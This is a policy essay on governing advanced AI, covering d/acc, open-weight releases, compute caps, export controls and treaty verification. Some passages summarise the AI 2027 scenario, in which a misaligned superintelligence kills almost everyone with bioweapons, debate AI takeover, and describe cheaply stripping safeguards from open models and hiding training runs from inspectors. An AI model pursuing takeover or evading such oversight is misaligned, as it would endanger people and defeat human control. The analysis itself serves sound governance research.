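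If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. He thinks a year of "wartime mode" can achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. In one version of the plan, manufacturers would put a chip in industrial AI hardware that lets the hardware run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work on every device or on none, so no government could quietly exempt its army.

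This is much more central control than d/acc's reputation suggests. Because all three bodies must sign, any one of them could switch off most of the world's AI by doing nothing. Buterin's design limits their power by stopping them from favouring one side, but that power is still enormous. Chipmakers would also have to install the mechanism in nearly all the relevant hardware years before the emergency. Anyone who thinks governments could bring that about should also think a pause of a year or two is feasible.

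Buterin differs from many pause advocates mainly over how long restraint can work. He accepts that it has worked in some cases, including nuclear non-proliferation so far, but he thinks it cannot work forever, because whoever finds the best ways to cheat will get ahead. He also expects that a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. He therefore calls both of his measures stopgaps. They would provide time, but the defences would have to be ready before the measures stopped working.

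### Can defence keep up with attack?

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and others, a superintelligent AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objected that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029 in the same scenario, and he argued that a world capable of this could also install filters and sensors.

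His calculation for airborne disease starts from R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks if defences bring that number below 1. He supposes that better air cuts transmission fourfold, instant testing cuts it threefold because infected people stay at home, and a stronger immune response in the airways cuts it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has an R0 of about 12 to 18, so it would stop spreading or come very close to stopping.

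The result depends heavily on how many people adopt the defences. If each measure reached only half of the people or buildings at random, better air would cut average transmission by a factor of 1.6, testing by 1.5 and immunity by 1.2. Together they would cut it by a factor of about 2.9 instead of 18. Each case of measles, with an R0 of 15, would still infect about five people, while case numbers for the original strain of Covid, with an R0 of about 3, would hold roughly steady. Adoption would not be random, either. In a d/acc scenario from the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, rich communities can afford several days of backup power while poorer regions remain exposed, and access to filters would probably be similarly unequal.

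Buterin is even more hopeful about software. If only attackers have a superhuman bug-finder, they will find many bugs, but if developers have one too, they can find the bugs before they release the program. He wants people to protect themselves against manipulation with a personal AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. He doesn't think defence has to be perfect, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack with a high chance of partly failing.

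In *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo agreed that such defences were plausible if an aligned superintelligence was competing with the misaligned one, but asked what would happen if all the superintelligences were misaligned. Another participant added that AIs seeking to take over could fail to build the crucial defence, or build a poor one. Even having hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would train their models with similar methods on similar data.

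Buterin's argument requires several AIs of comparable strength that don't share the same faults. In 2023 he doubted that such a balance would last. Ethereum's community had cut the share of its network running the most popular software from over 70 percent to under 45 percent, but only through deliberate effort, and he feared that a self-improving AI would pull ahead too fast for anyone to restore the balance. His argument is therefore more convincing about people who misuse AI than about an AI takeover, because human attackers don't control the supply of defences.

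Michael Nielsen, a physicist at the Astera Institute, doubts that defence will keep up even with human attackers. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) argues that AI may discover new dangers faster than institutions can respond to many of them. His main example is fire. People protect themselves by fireproofing their surroundings with building codes, alarms and better materials, not by trying to make matches that arsonists can't misuse. The United States spent more than $300 billion on this in 2014. Fire codes took generations to develop, even though people have always understood the danger of fire.

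Some dangers will come as a surprise. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because American physicists had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium inside it would be inert. Nielsen worries that AI will quickly find many such unforeseen possibilities, and thinks it very likely that some will be "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple ways to destroy civilisation. A defender who doesn't know what the attack will be can only prepare in general ways.

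Nielsen also denies that people can neatly separate protective knowledge from dangerous knowledge. A biologist developing a gene therapy learns how to get a virus past the immune system, which someone designing a plague also needs to know. If he is right, differential technology development will often fail at the level of basic science. It could still work at the level of equipment, since an ultraviolet lamp in a school ceiling is of no use to a terrorist. But the equipment has to be installed in millions of buildings, which is slow.

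Nielsen nevertheless rejects technological determinism. He thinks the number of possible technologies grows so fast that people will never invent most of them, so the institutions that guide invention matter. The market already supplies some kinds of safety. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years, because a crash is immediate, visible and ruinous for the airline. Markets do much worse when harm takes decades to appear or falls on strangers, as with asbestos and air pollution.

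### Whether people can steer invention

*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that d/acc depends on a culture in which engineers choose to build protective technology and admire one another for it. Such a culture would have to last for generations, and incentives often shape culture. This is a fair objection to moral appeals, but Buterin also proposes liability rules and public funding, which change the incentives. Economists have measured how well incentives can steer invention, mostly in energy, where they can count patents and track prices.

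*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) supports Buterin's claim that solar power did not become cheap on its own. The cost of solar panels fell by about 97 percent between 1980 and 2012. The paper models how much changes in factors such as silicon, cell efficiency and factory size contributed to the decline. It estimates that policies that enlarged the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, accounted for about 60 percent of it. Research, much of it publicly funded, was also important. The estimates rely on judgement about what caused each change, and they cannot show what would have happened without the policies.

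A study of the car industry comes closer to an experiment. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues, 2016) used patents from 80 countries over several decades. Fuel taxes differ between countries and car makers depend on different markets, so the researchers could compare firms that faced different fuel prices at the same time. When the fuel price a firm faced rose by 10 percent, it filed about 10 percent more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars and about 6 percent fewer on combustion engines. Firms also tended to continue with whatever they had worked on before. An early push can therefore have lasting effects, but a late one has to overcome years of work in the other direction.

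The European Union's carbon market had a smaller effect. Since 2005 it has required large industrial plants to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, but exempted plants below certain sizes. In *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016), Calel and Dechezleprêtre compared regulated companies with similar exempt ones. The market raised the regulated companies' low-carbon patenting by up to 10 percent without reducing their other patents. But these companies file only a small share of Europe's low-carbon patents, so the total rose by barely 1 percent.

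There is also evidence from vaccines, which Buterin would call a defensive technology. In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), the economist Amy Finkelstein studied American policies from 1986 to 1993 that made certain vaccines more profitable, for example by recommending hepatitis B vaccination for all infants. The number of clinical trials for new vaccines against the affected diseases rose about two and a half times relative to other diseases. A guaranteed market for air filters or secure software might work similarly.

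These studies make it hard to argue that nobody can influence the direction of invention, but they don't show that anyone can do so fast enough for AI. Solar power had more than thirty years to develop. If a subsidy made research 10 percent faster, a twenty-year programme would finish almost two years early, but a three-year programme only about three months early.

Clean and dirty cars also compete for the same buyers, so a fuel tax moves money towards electric motors. AI and air filters don't compete, so a government could triple its spending on filters without slowing AI, unless both needed the same scarce engineers. Regulators can also measure carbon in tonnes, but there is no agreed unit of defensiveness, and companies would have a strong incentive to describe their products as defensive to collect the subsidy. But AI may speed up defensive research, a kind of help that solar engineers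 in the 1980s didn't have. How much this helps depends on whether research or installation takes longer. It might help a lot with vaccines but only a little with rebuilding the ventilation of every school.

### Three arguments for open release

Masnick (2026), of the website Techdirt, reported in July that the Trump administration had considered banning or limiting open-weight models, amid alarm about Chinese competition. Nvidia, which sells the chips that people use to run such models, organised an open letter defending them. OpenAI and Google signed it only after their absence had become news. Anthropic did not sign, although it said it opposed a ban.

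Arguments for open release rest on quite different assumptions about whether AI development can be governed. Some people argue that restriction is futile because models spread anyway. Chinese companies will publish models even if American ones don't. Developers can also imitate a closed model by training their own on its answers (distillation), and the falling cost of training lets more people build a given model each year. Models have also leaked. In 2023, Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it online.

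According to this argument, nobody can govern access, which is partly right. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented. A law against publishing new models in one country would be fairly easy to enforce, because few companies can train a leading model and they are easy to find. A law against using models already downloaded around the world would be much harder to enforce. But nearly all powerful open models are available because a company decided to publish them, and OpenAI and Anthropic have sold access to their best models for years without publishing them. Much of the spread therefore depends on the choices of a handful of companies and their governments. An American ban would not bind Chinese companies, but an agreement with China might.

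Others defend openness because they expect restriction to work and to concentrate power. Palihapitiya attacked Amodei on these grounds, assuming that governments can control access and objecting to the result. In the threshold calculation, this objection lowers the value of success but not its probability.

Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, made a version of this argument against Alexander's plan for careful companies to race ahead, stop just before superintelligence and make it safe before the others catch up. He wrote that Alexander's tone is far more thoughtful than that of cruder calls for American dominance, but that both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys" and so should get there first. He asks people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted the same way, and he thinks the plan fails this test because, if several laboratories followed it,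 each would see the others as a threat. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he also expects national schemes for sharing AI's wealth to leave most people in other countries without an enforceable claim to it.

Open weights might not prevent this concentration, however. A small country or company can run the same published model as a large one, but an owner of a million chips can run far more copies of it than an owner of ten, and can keep the next model private. Publishing weights narrows the leading companies' advantage in software, but not in hardware or revenue.

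The third argument is that openness helps defenders. Buterin thinks defence is unrealistic mainly in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. A hospital or a small government with its own copy of a capable model can search its software for flaws without asking a foreign company for permission or sending it confidential records. But attackers get the same model. Defenders may gain more in software, where a developer can fix a flaw once and send the repair to every user, while attackers may gain more in biology, where nobody can update people's immune systems that way. The argument therefore depends on the balance between attack and defence in each field, and a person can accept it whatever they believe about governability. Buterin accepts it, but he does not think that building more powerful models becomes good just because the developer publishes them.

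Advocates often use all of these arguments together. But a restriction that fails cannot also create a monopoly, so the futility and concentration arguments are compatible only if the restriction works on some people and not on others. This could easily happen, since a ban might do little to stop a foreign intelligence service or a criminal gang and still deprive law-abiding universities and small businesses of access. Somebody who expects this has a strong case against a ban, but has also conceded that governments can control access for most people.

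### Why nobody can recall a release

A company that sells access to a closed model runs it on its own computers, so it can watch for misuse, ban a customer, fix a weakness or withdraw the model. Once the company publishes the parameters, it can't do any of this with the copies on other people's machines.

Users can also remove the safeguards. Nielsen describes an experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group spent only a few hundred dollars on further training to make an open language model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. As a safeguard, the Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants from the training data for Evo 2, its model of genomes. The finished model was very bad at designing human viruses. But the institute released the training code along with the model, so a user could probably train it on the missing viruses, and the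 institute warned of this in its paper.

A developer cannot undo the publication of a model, which is a good reason to wait when the dangers are unclear. That reason is much weaker if a rival is about to publish something equally capable, because waiting then delays the danger only until the rival's release. How much one company or country achieves by holding back depends on how far behind the others are.

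### Using the lag to prepare

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024) that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it estimated an average lag of about three months. The two estimates come from different methods, so the gap may not have shrunk by three quarters. In December 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were still some months behind. The gap between release dates also understates how much warning developers get before open models catch up, because developers can test a model before they release it. For example, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it in March 2023.

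In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She expects attempts to keep a capability scarce to become more intrusive as it gets cheaper to reproduce. She proposes that governments instead treat its appearance at the frontier as a warning and use the buffer to strengthen defenses against its misuse. For example, if a new model could help a novice make a virus, they might tighten screening of synthetic DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment.

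The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They consider it infeasible to limit powerful AI to a few trusted organisations for long, and think doing so would make society more fragile because everyone would depend on those few never failing. They would place defences where the harm occurs. For example, a model that helps to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a shop from a fraudster, but the recipient's email provider can check the sender and the links. On this view, access to powerful AI is nearly impossible to govern in the long run, but ordinary regulation can still address its use and consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades and doubt that superintelligence will cause sudden upheaval. A person who expects an AI takeover within two years has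 much less reason to rely on gradual adaptation.

The plan also needs some control over access. Frontier developers have to keep the new capability closed during the buffer, tell governments about it, and let defenders use it early. If the best model were open from its first day, there would be no buffer. The buffer also has to last until defences are ready. If defenders need two years and open models catch up in six months, people are exposed for eighteen months. Delaying open releases by six months, or finishing the defences six months sooner, would cut this to twelve months. Restrictions on open models and defensive acceleration would then both shorten the exposure, although their supporters often treat them as rivals.

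Cryptography has become a test case for defensive acceleration. At the start of December 2026, three American government agencies and a group of eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warned that AI would keep gaining abilities nobody had listed in advance, and that some might have terrifying consequences, especially if American closed models did not have a large lead. In this case the lead gives defenders some time, which complicates Buterin's objection to racing for one.

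The lag may not give defenders enough time. In 2024 the American standards agency proposed phasing out older encryption methods by 2035, a date that far off because banks, hospitals and governments use them in many systems that somebody has to find and replace. An attacker can also copy encrypted files now and read them years later, once the means exist, and no later upgrade will protect those files. A lag of some months helps when engineers can install a defence in weeks, but work on a defence that takes a decade has to begin long before anyone has seen the attack.

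## Chips, cheaper training and verification

Most plans for slowing AI, or for keeping it scarce while defenders prepare, rely on controlling computer chips. Only a few firms can make advanced chips, and a developer needs thousands of them to train a frontier model. Algorithms and model parameters are harder to control because anyone can copy them in minutes. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022, can do at most about 10^15 operations a second and might manage half that in training. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would need about 26,000 H100s for three months. Including cooling, they would use roughly as much electricity as 30,000 American homes, which is hard to hide.

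The supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Because almost all of these chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, Epoch AI can use customs records to estimate where they go. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch's finding that the United States acquired 78 percent of the world's new AI compute in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 percent of the chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, partly because it relies on weaker chips. Governments have legal powers that a research group like Epoch lacks, so they should be able to learn considerably more.

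### How a limit on compute would work

The most detailed plan comes from MIRI's technical governance team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades.

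The coalition would first track new chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could divert them. It would also have to find the chips that companies already own. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Scher and colleagues want to locate these older chips even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of chips outside the system, not their share of the total.

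Owners would then have to move their chips into monitored data centres, and nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) anywhere else. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips to check whether the owners were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

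Developers could train a model with up to 10^22 operations without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24 they would need approval and monitoring, and they could not go above 10^24. This limit is low, since DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations for R1 and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, and neither was the most capable model of its time. People could keep using existing models.

The limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s running at half speed would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations but about four years to reach 10^24. To reach the 10^24 ceiling in three months, a violator would need to hide about 260 H100s, which use as much electricity as 300 homes. A utility company probably wouldn't notice that, so the plan depends much more on knowing where the chips are than on monitoring electricity use.

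If a state cheated openly, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. In 2025, Scher and colleagues believed the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they acknowledged that the political will did not exist and that advances in AI could make the plan less effective.

### Cheaper training

The main threat to any such limit is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how fast this happens. They used 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that

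C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations in its training, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with exp(Δb/k) times less compute. Their central estimates were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which gives a factor of about six.

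At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold about every 1.3 years (log 10 / log 6). A capability that takes 10^26 operations today, or 26,000 H100s running for three months, would take 10^25 operations after 1.3 years and 10^24 after 2.6. Over the same three months, that would require 2,600 and 260 H100s respectively. The bottom of the draft treaty's range would also become ineffective. After 2.6 years, someone could match today's 10^24 model with 10^22 operations, which 16 unregistered chips could perform in two weeks without anyone's permission.

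The factor of six is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got central estimates of 4, 5 or 20, depending on which Llama generation they used, and their full range runs from 1 (no gain) to 50. Scher and colleagues relied on an earlier estimate of 3. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a landmark 2012 image-recognition model fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 1.7 a year.

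| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years from 10^26 to 10^25 | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 50 times | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Ho and colleagues also assumed that efficiency improves equally at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this. If most improvements help large training runs more than small ones, hidden clusters would gain less than the table implies.

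A treaty could respond by lowering its limits every year. But even if training efficiency tripled each year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Governments would then be policing home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They therefore propose to ban research into more efficient training as well. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, and propose monitoring those people through interviews, intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers. They regard this as regrettable but necessary.

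On December 4, 2026, Anthropic released figures that made the problem look more urgent. Jared Kaplan (2026), its chief science officer, wrote in the post *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outsiders had typically guessed too high.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 training operations to define a frontier model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, used the same number to decide which developers had to report to the government. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. Under SB 53, a company that has trained at least one model above the threshold has general duties, such as publishing a safety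 framework if its revenue is large enough. But it has to publish a report on a new model only if that model is also above the threshold, so one of the world's most capable models could be exempt if it was trained with fewer operations. SB 53 requires state officials to review the definition every year from 2027.

Readers of LessWrong quickly drew conclusions for international agreements. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), its author called the news really bad for most proposals that depend on verifying compute. Supporters of Plan A, for example, had reasoned that developers could safely publish their algorithms because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster big enough to use them. Another user thought that covert projects would now be easier, so a pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Anthropic's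 statement covers most of its models, so the strongest may have used more compute. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that newer methods had cut this by two thirds. By that estimate, matching it would still take 10^26 operations, and surpassing it would take more.

Nesov's numbers are guesses, but his point about the frontier is sound. The company with the most chips can use better algorithms too, so it will probably still have the most capable model. That matters a great deal if the danger comes from whoever is ahead, but it is less reassuring if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability. Controlling compute does more to affect who reaches that level first than who ever reaches it, because the first developer may need an enormous data centre while one who follows three years later may need only a few hundred chips.

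Capping the size of training runs would also slow progress without stopping it. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms alone would have produced about 0.3. A cap at today's level would therefore cut the pace roughly in half, though their range for the contribution from algorithms is 0.1 to 0.5. Limiting the total number of chips could have a larger effect, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, though he thinks algorithms have contributed most to recent progress.

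Regulators could also limit what a model can do instead of the resources used to train it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. More efficient algorithms would not undermine such a limit, since a better model has a lower loss however little compute its training used. But as Kaplan observes, pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers teach models to write code and solve problems. A company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. Inspectors would also need access to the model, which they don't need to count chips.

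### What export controls have done

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which is the nearest thing to a real test of control through compute. Chinese companies have continued to train strong models, but with much less hardware, and their domestic suppliers cannot make up the difference. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's flagship chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so the company will produce roughly 25 times less compute in total. Export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, and Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia through 2030.

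The overall gap is smaller because Chinese companies also buy and rent foreign chips. In November 2026, Dan Wang, who writes about China's economy, put it at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put it at nine to one. Wang also estimated that American laboratories were six to nine months ahead, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

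Chips still reach China illegally, though nobody has a reliable total. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a trade worth billions of dollars. *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* (Liu) reports that in October 2026 an Israeli security firm found 32 banned B300s linked to the network of state-owned China Telecom. Nvidia, which has an interest in avoiding tighter controls, called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" (Tom's Hardware, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*).

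Until recently, Chinese companies could also get around the controls legally by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to this loophole. The Commerce Department closed it with a new rule in November. Later that month, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reported that thousands of B300s had gone on sale, and that one seller attributed the surge to the rule.

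Prices are better evidence than anecdotes of how well the export controls work. In *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, Ferreira (2026) found that sellers in China openly offered servers with banned B300 chips for up to $3.4 million in November, five to six times the American price. These offers show that some chips get past the controls, but if smuggling were easy, competition among smugglers would have brought the price much closer to the American one. At that price, a buyer gets only a fifth or a sixth of the compute for the same money, so the controls act like a very heavy tax.

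The controls explain only part of the gap. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories were short of capital as well as chips. The internet company Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. American companies would probably have more compute even if China could buy chips freely.

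A lead in compute also produces a short lead in time. Suppose both countries have the same algorithms, which become six times more efficient each year, and both double their compute each year. Their effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, so a country with a seventh of the other's compute reaches the same capability log 7 / log 12 years later, or after about nine months. That is close to the lag that Wang reports, but the agreement may be luck, since other values in Ho and colleagues' range would give anything from five months to almost three years. Under the original assumptions, doubling the gap in compute adds only about three months.

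This helps explain why people draw different conclusions from the same figures. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes two American camps. Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls think the United States has a limited time to use its lead before AI can improve itself without human help, and can risk slowing down only if China slows too. The other camp, which included Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, expected no such turning point. They argued that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, and that selling to China would keep it dependent on American ones.

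Rhodium Group expects the policy to have a large effect on the hardware gap. If the government lets Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud providers, the gap peaks at 7:1 in 2027 and falls to between 3:1 and 5:1 by 2030. Strict enforcement would raise it from 6:1 to 12:1 in 2027. By 2030 it would be 17:1 if Chinese chipmaking did badly and 5:1 if it did well. On the calculation above, going from 6:1 to 12:1 would add about three months to China's lag. That would cover the 60 to 90 day waiting period Amodei proposes, but it would provide little of the many years Lifland wants.

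Parrack is more optimistic about what the United States could do with its hardware. He argues that a lead of several years in compute matters more than a lead of a few months in research, because AI models increasingly do the research. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point, so it could give up some of its lead for safety work and regain it later. This assumes that China cannot copy American models and methods, but Parrack concedes that American companies are not on course to protect them from a foreign state.

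However, a Stanford University study concluded in 2026 that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Readers who judge the controls by benchmark scores may conclude that they have failed, while those who judge them by the number of chips will think they work. Both can be right, because the United States has had a lot of control over who has the hardware but much less over how capable China's models are.

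### Checking compliance without giving away secrets

Export controls need no cooperation from China, but a treaty would require each side to let the other check what it was doing. Outsiders can already learn something without permission. In November 2026, for example, researchers found signs of Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). But such evidence arrives after the training has finished, too late for a treaty meant to prevent it.

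To catch a violation in progress, inspectors need to know what the chips are doing. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, and that the developer keep a full record of the training. Inspectors would later use some of the snapshots to repeat short stretches of the training on a computer that both sides trusted. If the results did not match, the developer had hidden something. The method assumes that inspectors know where all the chips are and that nobody can tamper with the device that saves the snapshots. Scher and colleagues think that technology for checking chips remotely is at an early stage, so they would begin with inspectors on site.

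A slowdown would need a different kind of check, because large data centres would keep running and companies would only have to use less of them for research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job its chips do, with the type of work, the user, the model and the hours of chip time. Auditors would check the logs, and the company would publish the totals. In their example, research on new capabilities takes 66 percent of a company's compute without pacing and 20 percent with it. They argue that companies with a strong motive to cheat could defeat the basic version of the scheme, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

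An error of 6 percent might be tolerable for a slowdown but far too large for a ban. If the error applies to all of a company's compute, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could misreport the work of 60,000 of them. Those chips could do 10^26 operations in under six weeks, and would pass the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 in about nine hours.

Better inspection would reduce the error, but the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal things a rival can use. A state will sign an agreement only if it expects to catch the other side cheating and the inspections it must accept don't endanger it. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, and the two states keep arming even though both would be better off with a deal. Coe and Vaynman found evidence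 of this in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

AI could make the trade-off worse. Learning where a data centre is tells an inspector's country where to aim a missile or a cyberattack, but learning how a company trains its models gives that country methods it can use immediately. If algorithms really become six times more efficient each year, a year's worth of American secrets would help China about as much as having six times as many chips, which would nearly cancel out a seven-to-one American lead in chips.

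A recent assessment of Anthropic shows the problem on a small scale. The company gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. An evaluator whom both sides trust can solve part of the problem, because METR could still examine that evidence, but readers have to take METR's word for what was redacted. The American and Chinese governments would be much less willing to rely on an evaluator's word, and Scher and colleagues expect each to insist on checking for itself.

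The trade-off also depends on what the agreement forbids. Under a ban on large training runs, inspectors mostly need to establish that no such run is taking place, which they can do without learning how one works. Under an agreement to slow down, large runs continue, so inspectors have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work, and the methods they see are still valuable. A slowdown may therefore need more intrusive inspection than a ban, although a ban needs more accurate inspection. This means a slowdown isn't necessarily easier to verify, even if governments may find it easier to accept politically.

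### Measuring control over compute

Several measurements would show whether governments are gaining or losing the ability to control AI through compute.

| Measurement | Figure in late 2026, unless dated | Sign of weaker control |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in training efficiency | about 6 times (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | faster gains, especially in small training runs |
| Compute used for frontier models | under 10^26 operations for most Claude models of 2026 (Kaplan) | more capable models that need no more compute |
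| Price of banned chips in China | 5 to 6 times the American price (Ferreira) | a price close to the American one |
| Huawei's output of compute | about 1/25 of Nvidia's (Somala and Bye) | a rapidly growing share |
| Lag of Chinese models | 6 to 9 months (Freedom Frequency) | a shorter lag while the gap in compute stays the same |
| Error in auditing compute | about 6 percent with strong auditing (Dean and Larsen) | auditors who miss hidden training runs in trials |

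Outsiders can estimate the prices, Huawei's output and the lag, but need the companies' help with the rest. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published a snapshot of how it divides its compute and promised to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. If other companies did the same, governments could see whether research was taking a growing share of the chips.

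The error in auditing is the hardest of these to estimate on paper, because it depends on how clever the cheaters are. Governments could measure it by experiment. One team would hide a forbidden training run among the ordinary work of a large data centre, and another would try to find it under the rules of a proposed treaty. The organisers would record how often the inspectors succeeded and which company secrets they learned. Two American companies could run the first trial without an agreement with China.

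## Past attempts to hold back a technology

A trial with hidden training runs could test whether inspectors detect cheating, but not whether governments would sign a treaty and comply with it for years. People on both sides look to history for evidence about whether governments would. A long pause is more plausible than it sounds if states and industries have often given up technologies they badly wanted. If they have given up only technologies they could easily do without, the Mechanize founders are probably right about AI.

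### Collections of restrained technologies

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has made the largest collection of cases of technologies being held back. He introduced it in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog. He describes the collection as a preliminary list of about 160 possible cases in which a technology was delayed, restrained or abandoned, and says many need much more investigation. He used his own judgement to rate how strong the restraint was in each case and how far the case applies to advanced AI.

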